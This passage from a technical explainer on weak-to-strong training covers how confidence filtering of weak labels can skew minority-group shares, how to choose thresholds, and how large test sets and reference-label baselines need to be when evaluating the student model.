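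A filter can also hurt the student by changing the mix of groups in its training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture. In their regression model, if the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student always beats its supervisor given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a pool, and the threshold accepts 4% of its labels and 19% of the others. The minority then makes up only 5% of the accepted labels (own arithmetic).

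### Choosing a threshold with the student in mind

A developer should choose the target level, the number of labels kept and the coverage of hard questions together. With learn-then-test, the developer can train a student at each of several certified thresholds and keep the best one, and the bound on the labels will still hold. Conformal selection allows this only with the simultaneous bound described earlier.

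The number of labels can matter more than the last few percentage points of label accuracy. In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.8% with 5,000 filtered labels and 30.2% with 10,000. But more labels don't always help. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 raised that student's score from 33.5% to 35.4% and lowered a smaller student's from 27.4% to 25.4%.

Coverage is easy to check because doing so requires no reference labels. The developer compares the accepted labels with the whole pool by subject, length and any available measure of difficulty. If the threshold has removed nearly all the labels in one of these groups, expert labels for some of those questions may be a better use of money than more calibration. Separate error rates for each subject can also reveal systematic errors if the audit is large enough.

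The student needs its own test, on questions with reference labels that represent its intended use, including the kinds whose labels the threshold rejected. An audit of only high-scoring labels saves money but can't serve as this test. Suppose two students differ by two percentage points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 2,600 questions to have a 90% chance of showing which is better (own arithmetic). If the developer uses one test to pick the best of several students, the winner's score on it will be biased slightly upward, and an unbiased estimate requires new questions.

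One of the students in this comparison should train on the reference labels alone. In the medical experiments of Xu and colleagues, adding unfiltered weak labels began to make the student worse once the developer had about 100 expert labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. They suggest adding weak labels only if the student trained on expert labels does worse than the weak supervisor on the same validation questions. This rule was right in 39 of 42 cases. Their students were small image networks, and these thresholds could be very different with filtered labels or a large language model. But certifying a 5% error rate took about 2,400 reference labels in the earlier example, and a developer who has bought that many should check whether the student still needs the weak ones.
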